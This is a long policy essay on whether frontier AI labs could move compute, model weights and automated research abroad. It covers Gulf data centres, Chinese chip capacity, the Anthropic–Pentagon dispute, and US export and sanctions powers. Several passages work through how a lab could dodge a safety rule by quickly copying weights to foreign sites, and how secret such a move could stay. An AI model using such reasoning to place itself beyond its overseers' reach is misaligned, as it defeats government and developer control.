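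AI could also make weaker chips more useful. Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from software that developers have tuned for years. Rewriting code to run fast on a Huawei chip is a well-defined job with a measurable result, the kind that AI agents do best. Chinese labs would benefit most, but American labs can use the same methods on better chips, so this would not necessarily close the gap between them.

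How soon automation brings benefits may matter more than any of this. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs, wants tighter controls on their access to compute. Rhodium Group says Anthropic's case rests on a short period in which the American lead in chips could decide who automates research first. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, has played down self-improving AI as a normal step in the technology's development and argued that tighter controls would only speed up China's move to self-reliance. Rhodium Group estimated how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies.

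| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent through large American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement of chip and remote-access controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If automated research gives the leader a decisive advantage within months, the 2027 column matters most, and a Chinese lab's prospects depend heavily on what Washington lets it rent. If the gains build up over years, Chinese factories have time to affect the outcome. Under strict enforcement, the American lead in 2030 is 17-fold if Chinese production grows slowly and 5-fold if it grows fast. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an unclear middle course between the two policies, in which Beijing keeps pursuing self-reliance whatever Washington does.

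## Data centres in the Gulf: what power and sites decide

American labs can run work abroad too, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are spending heavily to host it. Both have electricity, land and money but few AI researchers. Their deals so far suggest how much of a lab will move for power and sites when local talent is scarce.

### The campuses so far

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt (GW) AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) said it was the largest such project outside the United States and that the Emirati company G42 was leading a group of American partners. The UAE's national security adviser, its president's brother, controls G42. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster. In return for American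 chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up an AI company, Humain, in the same month, and the oil company Aramco has a 49% stake in it. The table shows the largest projects in late 2026.

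| Project | Planned capacity | Progress | Developer | Partners and tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 GW, of which Stargate UAE is 1 GW | First 200 MW due in 2026 | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank, Nvidia, Cisco |
| Humain's Saudi sites | 1.9 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | 84 MW to open in phases from late 2026 | Humain | Nebius, an unnamed US customer |
| xAI data centre in Saudi Arabia | 500 MW | Announced in November 2025 | Humain and xAI | xAI |

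Very little of this capacity is running. On 17 November, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a newswire release in IT Business Net, still described Stargate UAE's first 200 MW as due this year. Saudi Arabia's data centres, including those that do no AI work, had a total capacity of 467 MW in early 2026, according to Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026). That was seven times the 2021 total, but Humain alone wants four times the 2026 total by 2030.

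Most known tenants are foreign companies that want computing. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of Humain's new capacity is for an unnamed American customer. Nebius, a cloud company, is the first customer for Humain's planned campus at Neom, on the Red Sea, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and the use of its models in government, and funds in the region are reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

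These deals involve computing, money and sales, but none of them moves a lab's research staff to the Gulf. Humain comes closest to asking for that with a planned venture capital fund of at least $10 billion. Humain's chief executive says the fund will back only companies that commit to using Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to setting up a workforce in the country. A lab that wanted the money could therefore do some of its computing there and keep its researchers in San Francisco.

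A lab can take Gulf money without moving its computing to the Gulf. The UAE is paying for data centres in the United States as part of its deal with Washington, and an investment in OpenAI would fund computing wherever OpenAI chose to put it. Sovereign wealth can make a lab less dependent on American investors, but it gives the lab a reason to move towards the Gulf only when the investor attaches conditions like Humain's.

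### Chips on Washington's terms

The Gulf states can supply everything a large data centre needs except the chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). Earlier on the day of the authorisation, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000. Humain's latest plan with Nvidia uses 84 MW for about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kW for each chip and its supporting equipment. At that ratio, 600,000 chips would need almost 1.9 GW, Humain's entire target for 2030, while 35,000 would need about 110 MW.

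The UAE has since obtained better terms. A July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), allows the country's government agencies to receive advanced chips without a licence. It also allows this for eight American companies and their subsidiaries operating there: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list and would have to apply. Approval does not override separate American restrictions on certain end uses and customers.

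G42 and the related company Core42 have the same permission, but it expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it. G42 has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake. Saudi Arabia does not have the UAE's status, and a consultant quoted by Hancock thinks Humain is looking for outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement.

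So the hosts are moving towards American control to keep their supply of chips. This makes the Gulf a poor choice for a lab that wants to leave the United States altogether. OpenAI and xAI are on the approved list as companies with American headquarters. A lab that stays American can send work to the Gulf fairly easily, but one that moved its headquarters to Abu Dhabi would put its supply of chips at risk. The same is true under the November rule on Southeast Asia.

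The terms could also get worse if Congress adds new chip controls to the annual defence bill. After Nvidia's change of leadership in November, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected the company to honour its Gulf contracts but announce fewer deals and pay more attention to how customers use the chips.

### Power at home and abroad

The main argument for building data centres in the Gulf is that building them in the United States has become hard. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that a grid connection can take years in some American regions, and that permits, environmental reviews, scarce equipment and a shortage of skilled builders can add delays. Residents object that data centres use a great deal of power and water, raise electricity prices and create few jobs. Some counties already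 have moratoriums on new construction, and some state legislatures are advancing bipartisan bills for statewide ones. Some governors are turning to taxes on data centres' electricity use.

Developers can pay to get around some of these obstacles. New transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, but a developer can install gas turbines on its own site within weeks, according to Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. They expect on-site generation to supply 20% of the electricity for American AI data centres by 2030. In Texas, it accounts for more than half of the capacity planned by then. Turbines are in short supply too, so this will not work for everyone.

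A moratorium is different because a developer cannot pay to be exempt from it. The developer can still build in the next county, or in another state if the ban is statewide. This is small-scale regulatory arbitrage, and it does not take the lab out of the country. Restrictions would push computing abroad only if they covered most of the places in the United States with spare power.

The Gulf states offer cheap energy, permissive siting rules and wealthy investors. Fewer people there can stop a project. In Abu Dhabi, the man who controls the developer is also a senior member of the government, so a dispute between the developer and the government is unlikely to delay a permit for years.

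Cheap electricity matters least of these factors, because a year's supply costs only about 2% as much as the chips it runs. A lab racing its rivals would gain much more from getting power a year sooner than from getting it cheaply.

The Gulf may not be faster. Brookings notes that the United States still has one of the shortest waits for power in the world. The UAE's campus could eventually use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), so the UAE would have to build power stations as well as data centres. In Saudi Arabia, the developer DataVolt is trying to shorten the construction time of its $1 billion data centre at Neom (Martin, 2026, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*).

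Humain's borrowing also suggests that grid connections are a constraint. In November a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Up to $373 million of that is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve 1 GW, and the rest is for chips that would use about 25 MW. Nexithon interprets this as a bet that connections will become scarcer than chips. A simpler explanation is that substations take longer to build than chips take to deliver, and chips lose value quickly, so a sensible developer buys the chips last.

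### Where the world's AI capacity is going

If American restrictions were already driving AI computing abroad, plans for new data centres should show it. The best available count is by Xie and colleagues, who identified 9,946 data centres of all kinds from public records. They class a data centre as AI-oriented if public evidence shows it has AI hardware, AI workloads or a building designed for them. They also include sites whose power, cooling and other features closely resemble those of the confirmed ones. Some of the sites classed as AI-oriented therefore also do other work.

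| | 2024 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-oriented capacity worldwide | 13.8 GW | 48.5 GW |
| United States | 9.2 GW (67%) | 35.3 GW (73%) |
| China | – | 2.5 GW (5%) |
| United Kingdom | – | 1.4 GW (3%) |

The three countries together are projected to have 81% of the total in 2030, based on published expansion plans. Nearly all of that share is American, and the American share rises over the period. Despite the queues and moratoriums, developers seem to be planning most of their growth at home.

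The projection also implies that the Gulf will fall short of its targets. It ranks the United Kingdom third in 2030 with 1.4 GW, so it gives neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia more than that, although Humain alone is aiming for 1.9 GW. One reason for the gap is that Xie and colleagues reduce announced capacity to allow for projects that developers delay or never finish.

The projection's main weakness is that it counts only what companies disclose. China's 5% looks too low for a country that had 15% of frontier AI compute in 2026 by MUFG's summary, and its developers may publish less. If the Gulf states also publish little about individual sites, the projection understates their capacity too. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly expect North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region to have more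 than 90% of leading firms' capacity. They used a language model to analyse company reports, policy documents and news about six large American companies. This leaves out G42 and Humain, so the study is poor evidence about what the Gulf will build for itself.

### Which work has to be near its users

Older data centres are spread out because cloud companies wanted them close to customers. Chen and colleagues found that AI data centres instead tend to cluster where there is power, good networks and favourable policy. A network delay that would spoil a video call doesn't matter for a training run, because no user is waiting for a response.

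A message from San Francisco to Abu Dhabi and its reply take at least 0.13 seconds, because the cities are about 13,000 km apart and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. Cables do not follow the shortest path, so a quarter of a second is more realistic. That delay is awkward for a voice assistant or for software that completes a programmer's line of code, but it matters little to a customer waiting ten minutes for a model to write a report. Brookings is broadly right that serving users is sensitive to delay and training much less so, but a growing part of what labs sell could run almost anywhere.

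Like training, automated research is little affected by network delays. Suppose an automated researcher works for eight hours and consults a server on another continent 1,000 times, waiting a quarter of a second each time. It loses about four minutes, or less than 1% of its working time. The people supervising it would hardly notice the delay either, since they read its results after it has worked for minutes or hours.

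Moving large files is a bigger problem than network delay. An AI researcher that constantly inspects the models it has trained should be in the same data centre as its experiments, or at least in one with a fast connection to them. A lab would therefore move some copies of its AI researcher together with the chips they run on and the chips for their experiments. These could fit into a site of 20 or 50 MW, far smaller than a frontier training cluster.

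This gives automated research a wider choice of sites than either training or customer service. Those sites include Texas and Tennessee as well as Abu Dhabi, so the work won't necessarily go abroad just because it doesn't have to be near users. Where it goes depends on other differences between sites, such as how soon power is available, how safe the site is and what the law allows. If a safety rule delayed certain experiments for six months in one country, and the lab had spare chips in another, that rule could easily become the most important difference.

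### Drones, theft and the host

On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Kelvin Chan's *Iran’s revenge* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that drones hit two in the UAE directly and that another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Amazon advised customers in the region to move their work elsewhere.

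Six months later Amazon told customers that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). A zone is a group of data centres that Amazon keeps separate from the others in the region so that one fault cannot disable them all. But the zones in a region are all within 100 km of one another. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain reached several zones at once, which was more than Amazon had designed its services to withstand.

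A lab could protect its models and research records, but not its chips, by keeping copies on another continent. At Stargate UAE's price, losing a 200 MW block would mean losing about $6 billion of equipment and buildings, and the AI systems doing research there would stop working unless the lab had spare chips elsewhere.

The campus is now a potential target. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE and showed its location, near an air base that hosts American troops. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE is now revising its plans. The first phase is likely to go ahead with extra protection, and the other 4 GW will probably be spread across the country instead of built on a single site of 26 square kilometres. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and sites inside mountains. Brookings warns that such measures are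 expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones, or attacks on the power supply. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

Spreading out the campus would harm the largest training runs much more than automated research. The war may therefore push the Gulf towards sites that suit automated research.

The risk of theft is a stronger reason to keep that research at home. Brookings puts inference for research in the same category as training, because both bring a lab's most valuable models and software together in one place. Foreign intelligence services or employees could steal model weights, sabotage the equipment or secretly alter the models. If AI research were automated, a thief who copied the weights would have the lab's research workforce as well as its product, and would need only chips to run it. A lab could reduce the risk by sending older or weaker models abroad, but it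 would then be moving only its less important research.

The host government might also have the legal power to demand data or to require changes in how a site operates, and even a close ally's interests can differ from those of the United States. Brookings points out that a host gains leverage as more computing depends on it, because moving out is slow and costly. Bitcoin miners in Kazakhstan had a similar problem, but their machines were cheap enough to abandon.

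At present the Gulf states have good reason not to use this leverage. They need new American chips every few years, and G42's permission to buy them will soon expire. A Gulf state would have more reason to use it if a lab kept a large part of its computing there and the state no longer feared losing its supply of chips. Even then, the lab's home government could apply its laws to the American companies that operate the sites.

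### Rebuilding half a lab abroad

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing equivalent to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would have needed 2.4 GW. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so OpenAI probably used less, and 2 GW is a reasonable round number. Moving half of that computing would take about 1 GW, the size of Stargate UAE.

Rebuilding half of OpenAI's capacity as it stood then would therefore cost about $30 billion. The Straits Times does not specify what the $30 billion covers, but it is enough to include chips, since a gigawatt of H100s would cost about $21 billion. The total is large for a lab, at the upper end of the financing round the Gulf funds are discussing, but it is less than 5% of what America's biggest technology companies are spending on compute in 2026.

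Shipping existing chips would save much of the money but stop the work they were doing. A lab that rents its chips can rarely make that choice, because the owners have their own reasons to keep the chips where they are.

The time needed to build a full gigawatt is harder to estimate. The partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, and if the first 200 MW opens by the end of 2026, it will have taken about a year and a half. A gigawatt needs five blocks of that size, so the total time depends on how much their construction overlaps.

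| How the developer builds five blocks of 200 MW | Time to reach 1 GW |
|---|---|
| All at the same time | 1.5 years |
| Starting a new block every six months | 3.5 years |
| One after another | 7.5 years |

The last row overestimates the time, because the first block includes groundwork that the others can use. The first row is achievable only with enough builders, transformers and power for all five blocks at once. Between two and four years seems most likely, assuming nobody bombs the site.

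Moving people is much quicker than building data centres. A researcher with a job offer and a visa can usually move within months, so a lab could probably relocate most of those willing to go within a year, though no frontier lab has tried this on such a scale. Paying 2,000 of them $1.5 million each to move would cost $3 billion, a tenth as much as the data centres. The difficulty is persuading researchers and their families to live in Abu Dhabi.

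Automation would therefore remove the need to move researchers, which was already the cheaper and quicker part of the move. A lab with no human researchers would still have to wait two to four years for its gigawatt of power. If its home government cut it off from its American data centres in the meantime, it would have only half of its computing. In the earlier example, that loss reduced a largely automated lab's research effort by about half.

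A growing lab could shift abroad by putting its new capacity there, without closing any site at home. If its computing doubled every year and all the new capacity went abroad, half of its computing would be abroad after one year. A lab with 2 GW would have to open another 2 GW abroad in that year. The Gulf is nowhere near that pace, since the first block of Stargate UAE would add only a tenth as much. Other regions might supply some of the rest, and a lab that wanted to move only its automated research would need far less than half of its computing abroad.

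A lab could also build this capacity without intending to avoid a rule. It might open sites abroad because power was available sooner or because an investor asked for it. If a strict safety law came later, the lab could move to those sites without waiting years for construction, and moving its automated researchers would take about as long as copying their weights. It would still have to displace whatever was running on the chips there, and it would need its home government not to intervene.

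## The Anthropic dispute with the Pentagon: could a US lab leave?

In 2026 Anthropic had more reason to leave the United States than any frontier lab before it. The Pentagon labelled the company a security risk, the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from its best models, and politicians in Germany and Austria proposed bringing it to Europe. Anthropic stayed. It wanted tighter limits on military use of AI than the government did, so it was not trying to escape a safety rule. But the dispute is good evidence of what the US government can do to a lab that displeases it, and therefore of whether such a lab could leave.

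### A contract dispute and an export order

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and the company refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered Claude removed within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

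No American company had received this label before. Hegseth also claimed that the Pentagon could refuse to deal with any firm that did any business with Anthropic. The law firm Willkie (2026) points out that the statute he relied on covers only products and services bound for the Pentagon. Hegseth's broader reading would have hurt Anthropic far more, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing, also sell to the military.

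Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse (2026)) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, since it had reversed panel rulings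 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Commerce Department's action was shorter but more drastic. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign staff at Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

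The government was worried about a jailbreak that might help attackers find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws that other companies' models could also find. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted organisations from the licence for Mythos 5, and at the end of the month it withdrew all the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and to work with the government on protocols for future ones. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

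### The European offers

In March Matthias Mieves, digital policy spokesperson for Germany's Social Democrats, asked the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission to offer Anthropic a base in Berlin, Paris or Munich. He also wanted an alliance of European investors, including pension funds, and a promise that European governments would become partners of the company. He told DW's *AI* (2026) that the plan would probably not work and that he wanted Europeans to think bigger. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, doubted that Anthropic could leave the US, given its ties to American investors, cloud providers and capital markets. He preferred a joint research lab in Europe, which might stop European researchers from emigrating.

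Austria's state secretary for digitalisation made a similar proposal in June, after the export order, without explaining how the EU could carry it out (Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*). The British government worked on more modest proposals for a bigger London office and a second stock-market listing there, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*. Anthropic could accept both without moving its headquarters or any chips.

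Leicht, writing just after the Pentagon's announcement, argues that nobody can poach a frontier lab outright. Amazon was bringing about a million Trainium2 chips online for Anthropic on a 2.2-gigawatt campus, and Anthropic also had capacity coming from Google and a separate $50 billion data centre deal. Europe has roughly 57,000 public chips, or one for every 17 or 18 at the Amazon campus, though this ratio is only a rough guide because the chips differ in speed. Europe's most ambitious private project, a 1-gigawatt site in France, had only reached a memorandum of understanding. The EU's planned "gigafactories" would not open before 2028, and a lab that waited for them would fall years behind its rivals.

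Anthropic also wanted to sell shares before OpenAI did, to attract the big investors and enthusiasts who were waiting to buy into an AI company. If it had moved, it would have had to reassure all of them again while OpenAI went first. Leicht adds that Anthropic is especially unwilling to lose time because it believes the next few years will decide the AI race. A lab that expects AI to speed up its research soon has the most to lose from a year of disruption, so automation becomes a reason to stay during the same period when it is supposed to make leaving easier.

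### Expanding abroad by degrees

Allied governments could encourage the gradual expansion that Leicht prefers by offering long contracts to use the labs' models and persuading sovereign wealth and pension funds to invest. Countries in the chip supply chain could give favoured labs priority for equipment. Allied governments would also have to compete with American corporate tax rates and let developers build their own power stations.

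The host countries would gain leverage over the labs. If a group of them could switch off a tenth of the world's computing used to run models, prices would jump everywhere, much as a small oil producer can affect the oil price. Labs might still accept this because some government has power over their computing wherever it is, and after March 2026 they had reason to spread that risk.

One of Leicht's conditions is that host countries let these labs train at least as freely as they could in the United States, with exemptions from copyright and data protection law. Otherwise the labs would run services for customers in Europe but keep developing their models at home. This condition matters for regulatory arbitrage because even a plan meant to bring labs to more stable democracies depends on the hosts relaxing their rules on training. Hosts competing for labs could relax those rules further,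 and could also relax safety rules if a lab disliked those most.

The plan also needs Washington's consent. Leicht expects the administration to retaliate if it believes allies are taking its labs away, and wants it to keep the power to limit technology transfers. If the administration agreed to the plan, a lab could have a large presence abroad, but the American government would decide how much of the lab's best technology could go there.

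### What the president could block

Redwood Research considers a company that tries to escape American control completely by moving its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad. It expects a political shock comparable to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and argues that the president could use existing powers to stop nearly everything from leaving except individual staff. Taking over the company would be harder than blocking the move, because a president cannot seize private property without Congress and the parts of the Defense Production Act that might have allowed it have expired.

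The argument about chips rests on the Export Administration Regulations. Taking a chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner does not sell it, but whether the owner needs a licence depends on the destination. The November 2026 rule, as Morrison Foerster describes it, does not cover Germany, France, Britain or Canada, so it would not by itself stop a lab from shipping chips to Munich.

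The government could change that quickly. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped chip exports by country and, according to Redwood Research, required companies to keep at least half of their computing in the United States. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, but a president who wanted to restrict exports to allies as well as rivals could use it as a model.

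Anthropic also rents its chips, which would make leaving hard even without any new rule. Amazon would have to agree to ship its own chips abroad for a departing customer, and would remain subject to American law afterwards. Smuggling could not move enough chips. Redwood Research notes that smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time, whereas a frontier lab would need millions.

### Are model weights under export control?

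The essay calls it illegal to take a lab's intellectual property abroad. One critic objected online that some intellectual property needs an export licence but that model weights probably do not. The critic was right about the standing rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule briefly put weights on the list of controlled items and that nothing has replaced it.

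A lab cannot rely on that gap, because the Commerce Department can act without adding weights to the list. It can send a company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular item, effective at once and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often sent such letters to stop chip sales that might help China develop weapons, but had never sent one as broad as the one it sent Anthropic. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that the department did not consult other agencies and did not have to (S&P Global (2026)).

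The legal basis for the June letter is doubtful. The letter cited a power over emerging technologies and a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners of every nationality. It also treated typing a question into a model as receiving the technology behind it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 in which the Commerce Department took the opposite view of remote access to software. At least one customer sued to annul the letter.

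These weaknesses would help a departing lab less than they helped Anthropic's customers. It is hard to argue that Anthropic has sent its weights abroad when a customer never sees them, but a lab that copies its weights to a server in Munich has done so. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export control, because they are the technology itself. The department would still have to justify requiring a licence for an ally like Germany, perhaps by arguing that a foreign power could steal the weights there. That requirement would be easier to defend in court than a ban on foreigners using a chatbot.

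A lab could also argue that moving its weights abroad is protected speech. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. Export law exempts software that its maker has already distributed widely, so a lab might exempt its weights from export controls by publishing them. But publishing would give its best model to every rival and leave the lab with much less of a business to move.

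Timing matters more than any of these arguments, because a lab can copy its weights abroad in under an hour, and doing so may be legal until a letter arrives. A lab with servers in Europe might already have a copy there. But the June letter also covered transfers between foreign countries and within the same country. If a court accepted that wording, a lab would need permission to transfer even a copy that was already abroad. The government could enforce this as long as the lab's managers, money or suppliers were within its reach.

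### Freezing the money

The essay's argument about money relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. When a domestic company pays its American staff, there is little the president can block. But a company moving abroad has to pay foreign landlords, buy foreign equipment and probably set up a foreign parent company, each of which creates the foreign interest the law requires.

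The foreign threat is harder to show, since an American company would be making the decision to leave. The government would presumably say the threat is that another country would gain control of frontier AI, and Redwood Research thinks the courts have read the law broadly enough to allow that argument. But the courts do enforce some limits. The Supreme Court ruled against President Trump when he used the same act to impose tariffs. Redwood Research considers that case very different because tariffs are taxes, whereas the act is meant for blocking transactions.

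The act gives the president less power over model weights. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using it to control "informational materials", and the customer who sued over the June letter argues that the models and their answers fall into that category. According to the Harvard Law Review, the act would have been an even weaker basis for the order than export law. A government that wanted to stop a lab from moving would therefore use export law to control its weights and emergency powers to control its money.

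Losing access to American finance would hurt the lab at least as much as a frozen account. Nearly every large international bank does business in the United States and would not risk that business for a lab under sanctions. The lab would also lose its American investors. One of the essay's critics thought this point alone settled the question, citing Crunchbase figures for 2025 of $340 billion in American venture investment and $58 billion in European. Gulf funds could fill part of the gap, but only if their governments were willing to anger Washington.

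### Objections to the Redwood argument

The critics' most practical suggestion was for a lab to move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting data centres in the United States. Existing law does not clearly forbid this, because remote use of American chips by a German company falls outside the November rule. The move might change where the lab paid tax, but the lab would still depend on the US government. Leicht expects that the administration would cut off a newly European Anthropic's access to Amazon's data centres if it wanted to. Emergency powers would also apply more easily to the lab's contracts once it was foreign.

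Another critic argued that the location of today's chips would soon stop mattering because a lab needs new ones every year. This is partly right, since a lab willing to wait could leave its old chips behind and install new ones elsewhere. But the factories that make new chips are already subject to American rules, so the lab's need for new chips would give the government more control over its future than the government would lose as the old chips stopped mattering.

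Some doubted that Washington would use its powers, since it was allowing Nvidia to sell chips to China. The essay's author accepted this as weak evidence of a permissive administration, but thought a lab's departure would be different. Chip sales bring profits to American companies and may keep foreign customers dependent on those companies. Letting a lab leave would bring no comparable benefit, and the government could not easily force it to return.

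The critics also asked where a lab would go. China and the EU were the only other powers they thought large enough to protect one, and Europe depends heavily on American cloud services. Canada trades too much with the United States to resist it for long. One reply was that a lab with nearly human-level AI might change the balance of power and make its host more independent. But the lab would still be on American soil when it first had such a system, and the government could send troops to take the servers.

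Staff are the exception. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French lab Mistral, and the American government did not object. The author conceded that people could probably leave, even to join foreign labs, but argued that they could not keep up without the chips, money and intellectual property. A sudden mass departure would also alarm politicians far more than a few people leaving each year.

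### The same move with few human staff

Redwood Research argues that a lab could not leave in secret because it would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of employees and move large amounts of equipment and money. Automation would make the coordination much easier. If 50 people ran a lab and AI did the rest of the work, all of them could fly to another country in a weekend, possibly before any journalist noticed.

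The lab would still struggle to keep the move secret, because the companies that supply its computing power can see much of what it does and have their own dealings with the government. According to Rozenshtein, the complaint that led to the June order reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers. A supplier willing to report a jailbreak would have even more reason to report a customer that was copying its models abroad and cancelling its contracts.

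The essay also considers a lab that gives up its American assets and starts again abroad. Its author thinks this would fail unless the lab was already far ahead. Automation would probably make failure more likely. The next table uses Whitfill and Wu's formula, with equal weights on labour and compute, to show how much of its research effort a lab would keep if it escaped with only a tenth of its compute. The tenth is an invented figure. The table assumes that the fully automated lab runs both its experiments and its AI researchers on the remaining compute.

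| Elasticity of substitution | Human staff, all of whom move | Human staff, 60% of whom stay behind | Fully automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 23% | 10% |
| 0.89 | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If people can partly make up for missing compute, a lab staffed by people keeps more of its research effort when it moves than an automated lab does, even if most of the staff refuse to go. The automated lab takes its whole workforce as model weights but can run only a tenth of it. It would keep more of its research effort if it had built up compute abroad beforehand, as Leicht's plan would allow.

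An automated lab would also be more exposed to financial pressure. According to the essay, a lab under sanctions would struggle to pay salaries. That would matter less with 50 employees, but the lab would have to pay for electricity, chips and data centres on a scale impossible to hide from banks.

Automating research would also extend the reach of export law. Under the June letter, Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's newest models for two weeks. A lab with few employees would be less affected by such a rule. But the government can require a licence before a lab sends an AI model that does research abroad, whereas it generally can't stop an American researcher from leaving the country. If most of a lab's researchers are copies of one model, a single letter can restrict nearly all of them.

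The government would also have stronger motives to keep a lab in the country. Leicht expects the United States to replace income tax lost to automation with corporate tax on the companies whose AI does the work. If so, the government would lose part of its tax base when such a company left. The company would also take abroad an AI research workforce that another country could seize, copy or put to military use. Local politicians might care less, though, because a lab with few employees would take few jobs with it.

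Portable weights therefore help a lab mainly while the government is indifferent, because the lab can then send copies to any foreign site with suitable chips. In a confrontation, officials have a reason to act early because they know the weights could be gone within hours. A cautious government might require licences for all frontier weights in advance, so that a lab would need permission even for routine transfers between its own data centres.

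### How believable is a threat to leave?

Anthropic did not publicly use the European offers to bargain with Washington. Leicht had warned that the offers would give it no leverage because the administration knew it could not leave. He also warned that Anthropic might have to reject them loudly to avoid looking disloyal. By the autumn, Anthropic was fighting the label in court and had made commitments to the Commerce Department to get its models back. This was a good time to threaten to leave if doing so could have influenced Washington, but one case is weak evidence, especially since the Pentagon's actions threatened Anthropic's sales more than its ability to do research.

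Doubts about the government's legal powers would not make a lab's threat to leave much stronger, because a lab has to obey an order while it challenges it. The Commerce Department's letter took effect within hours, and the department withdrew it before the court hearing the customer's lawsuit could decide whether it was lawful. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's label more than eight months after receiving it. A lab whose money or weights were frozen for that long might fall behind the frontier even if it won its case.

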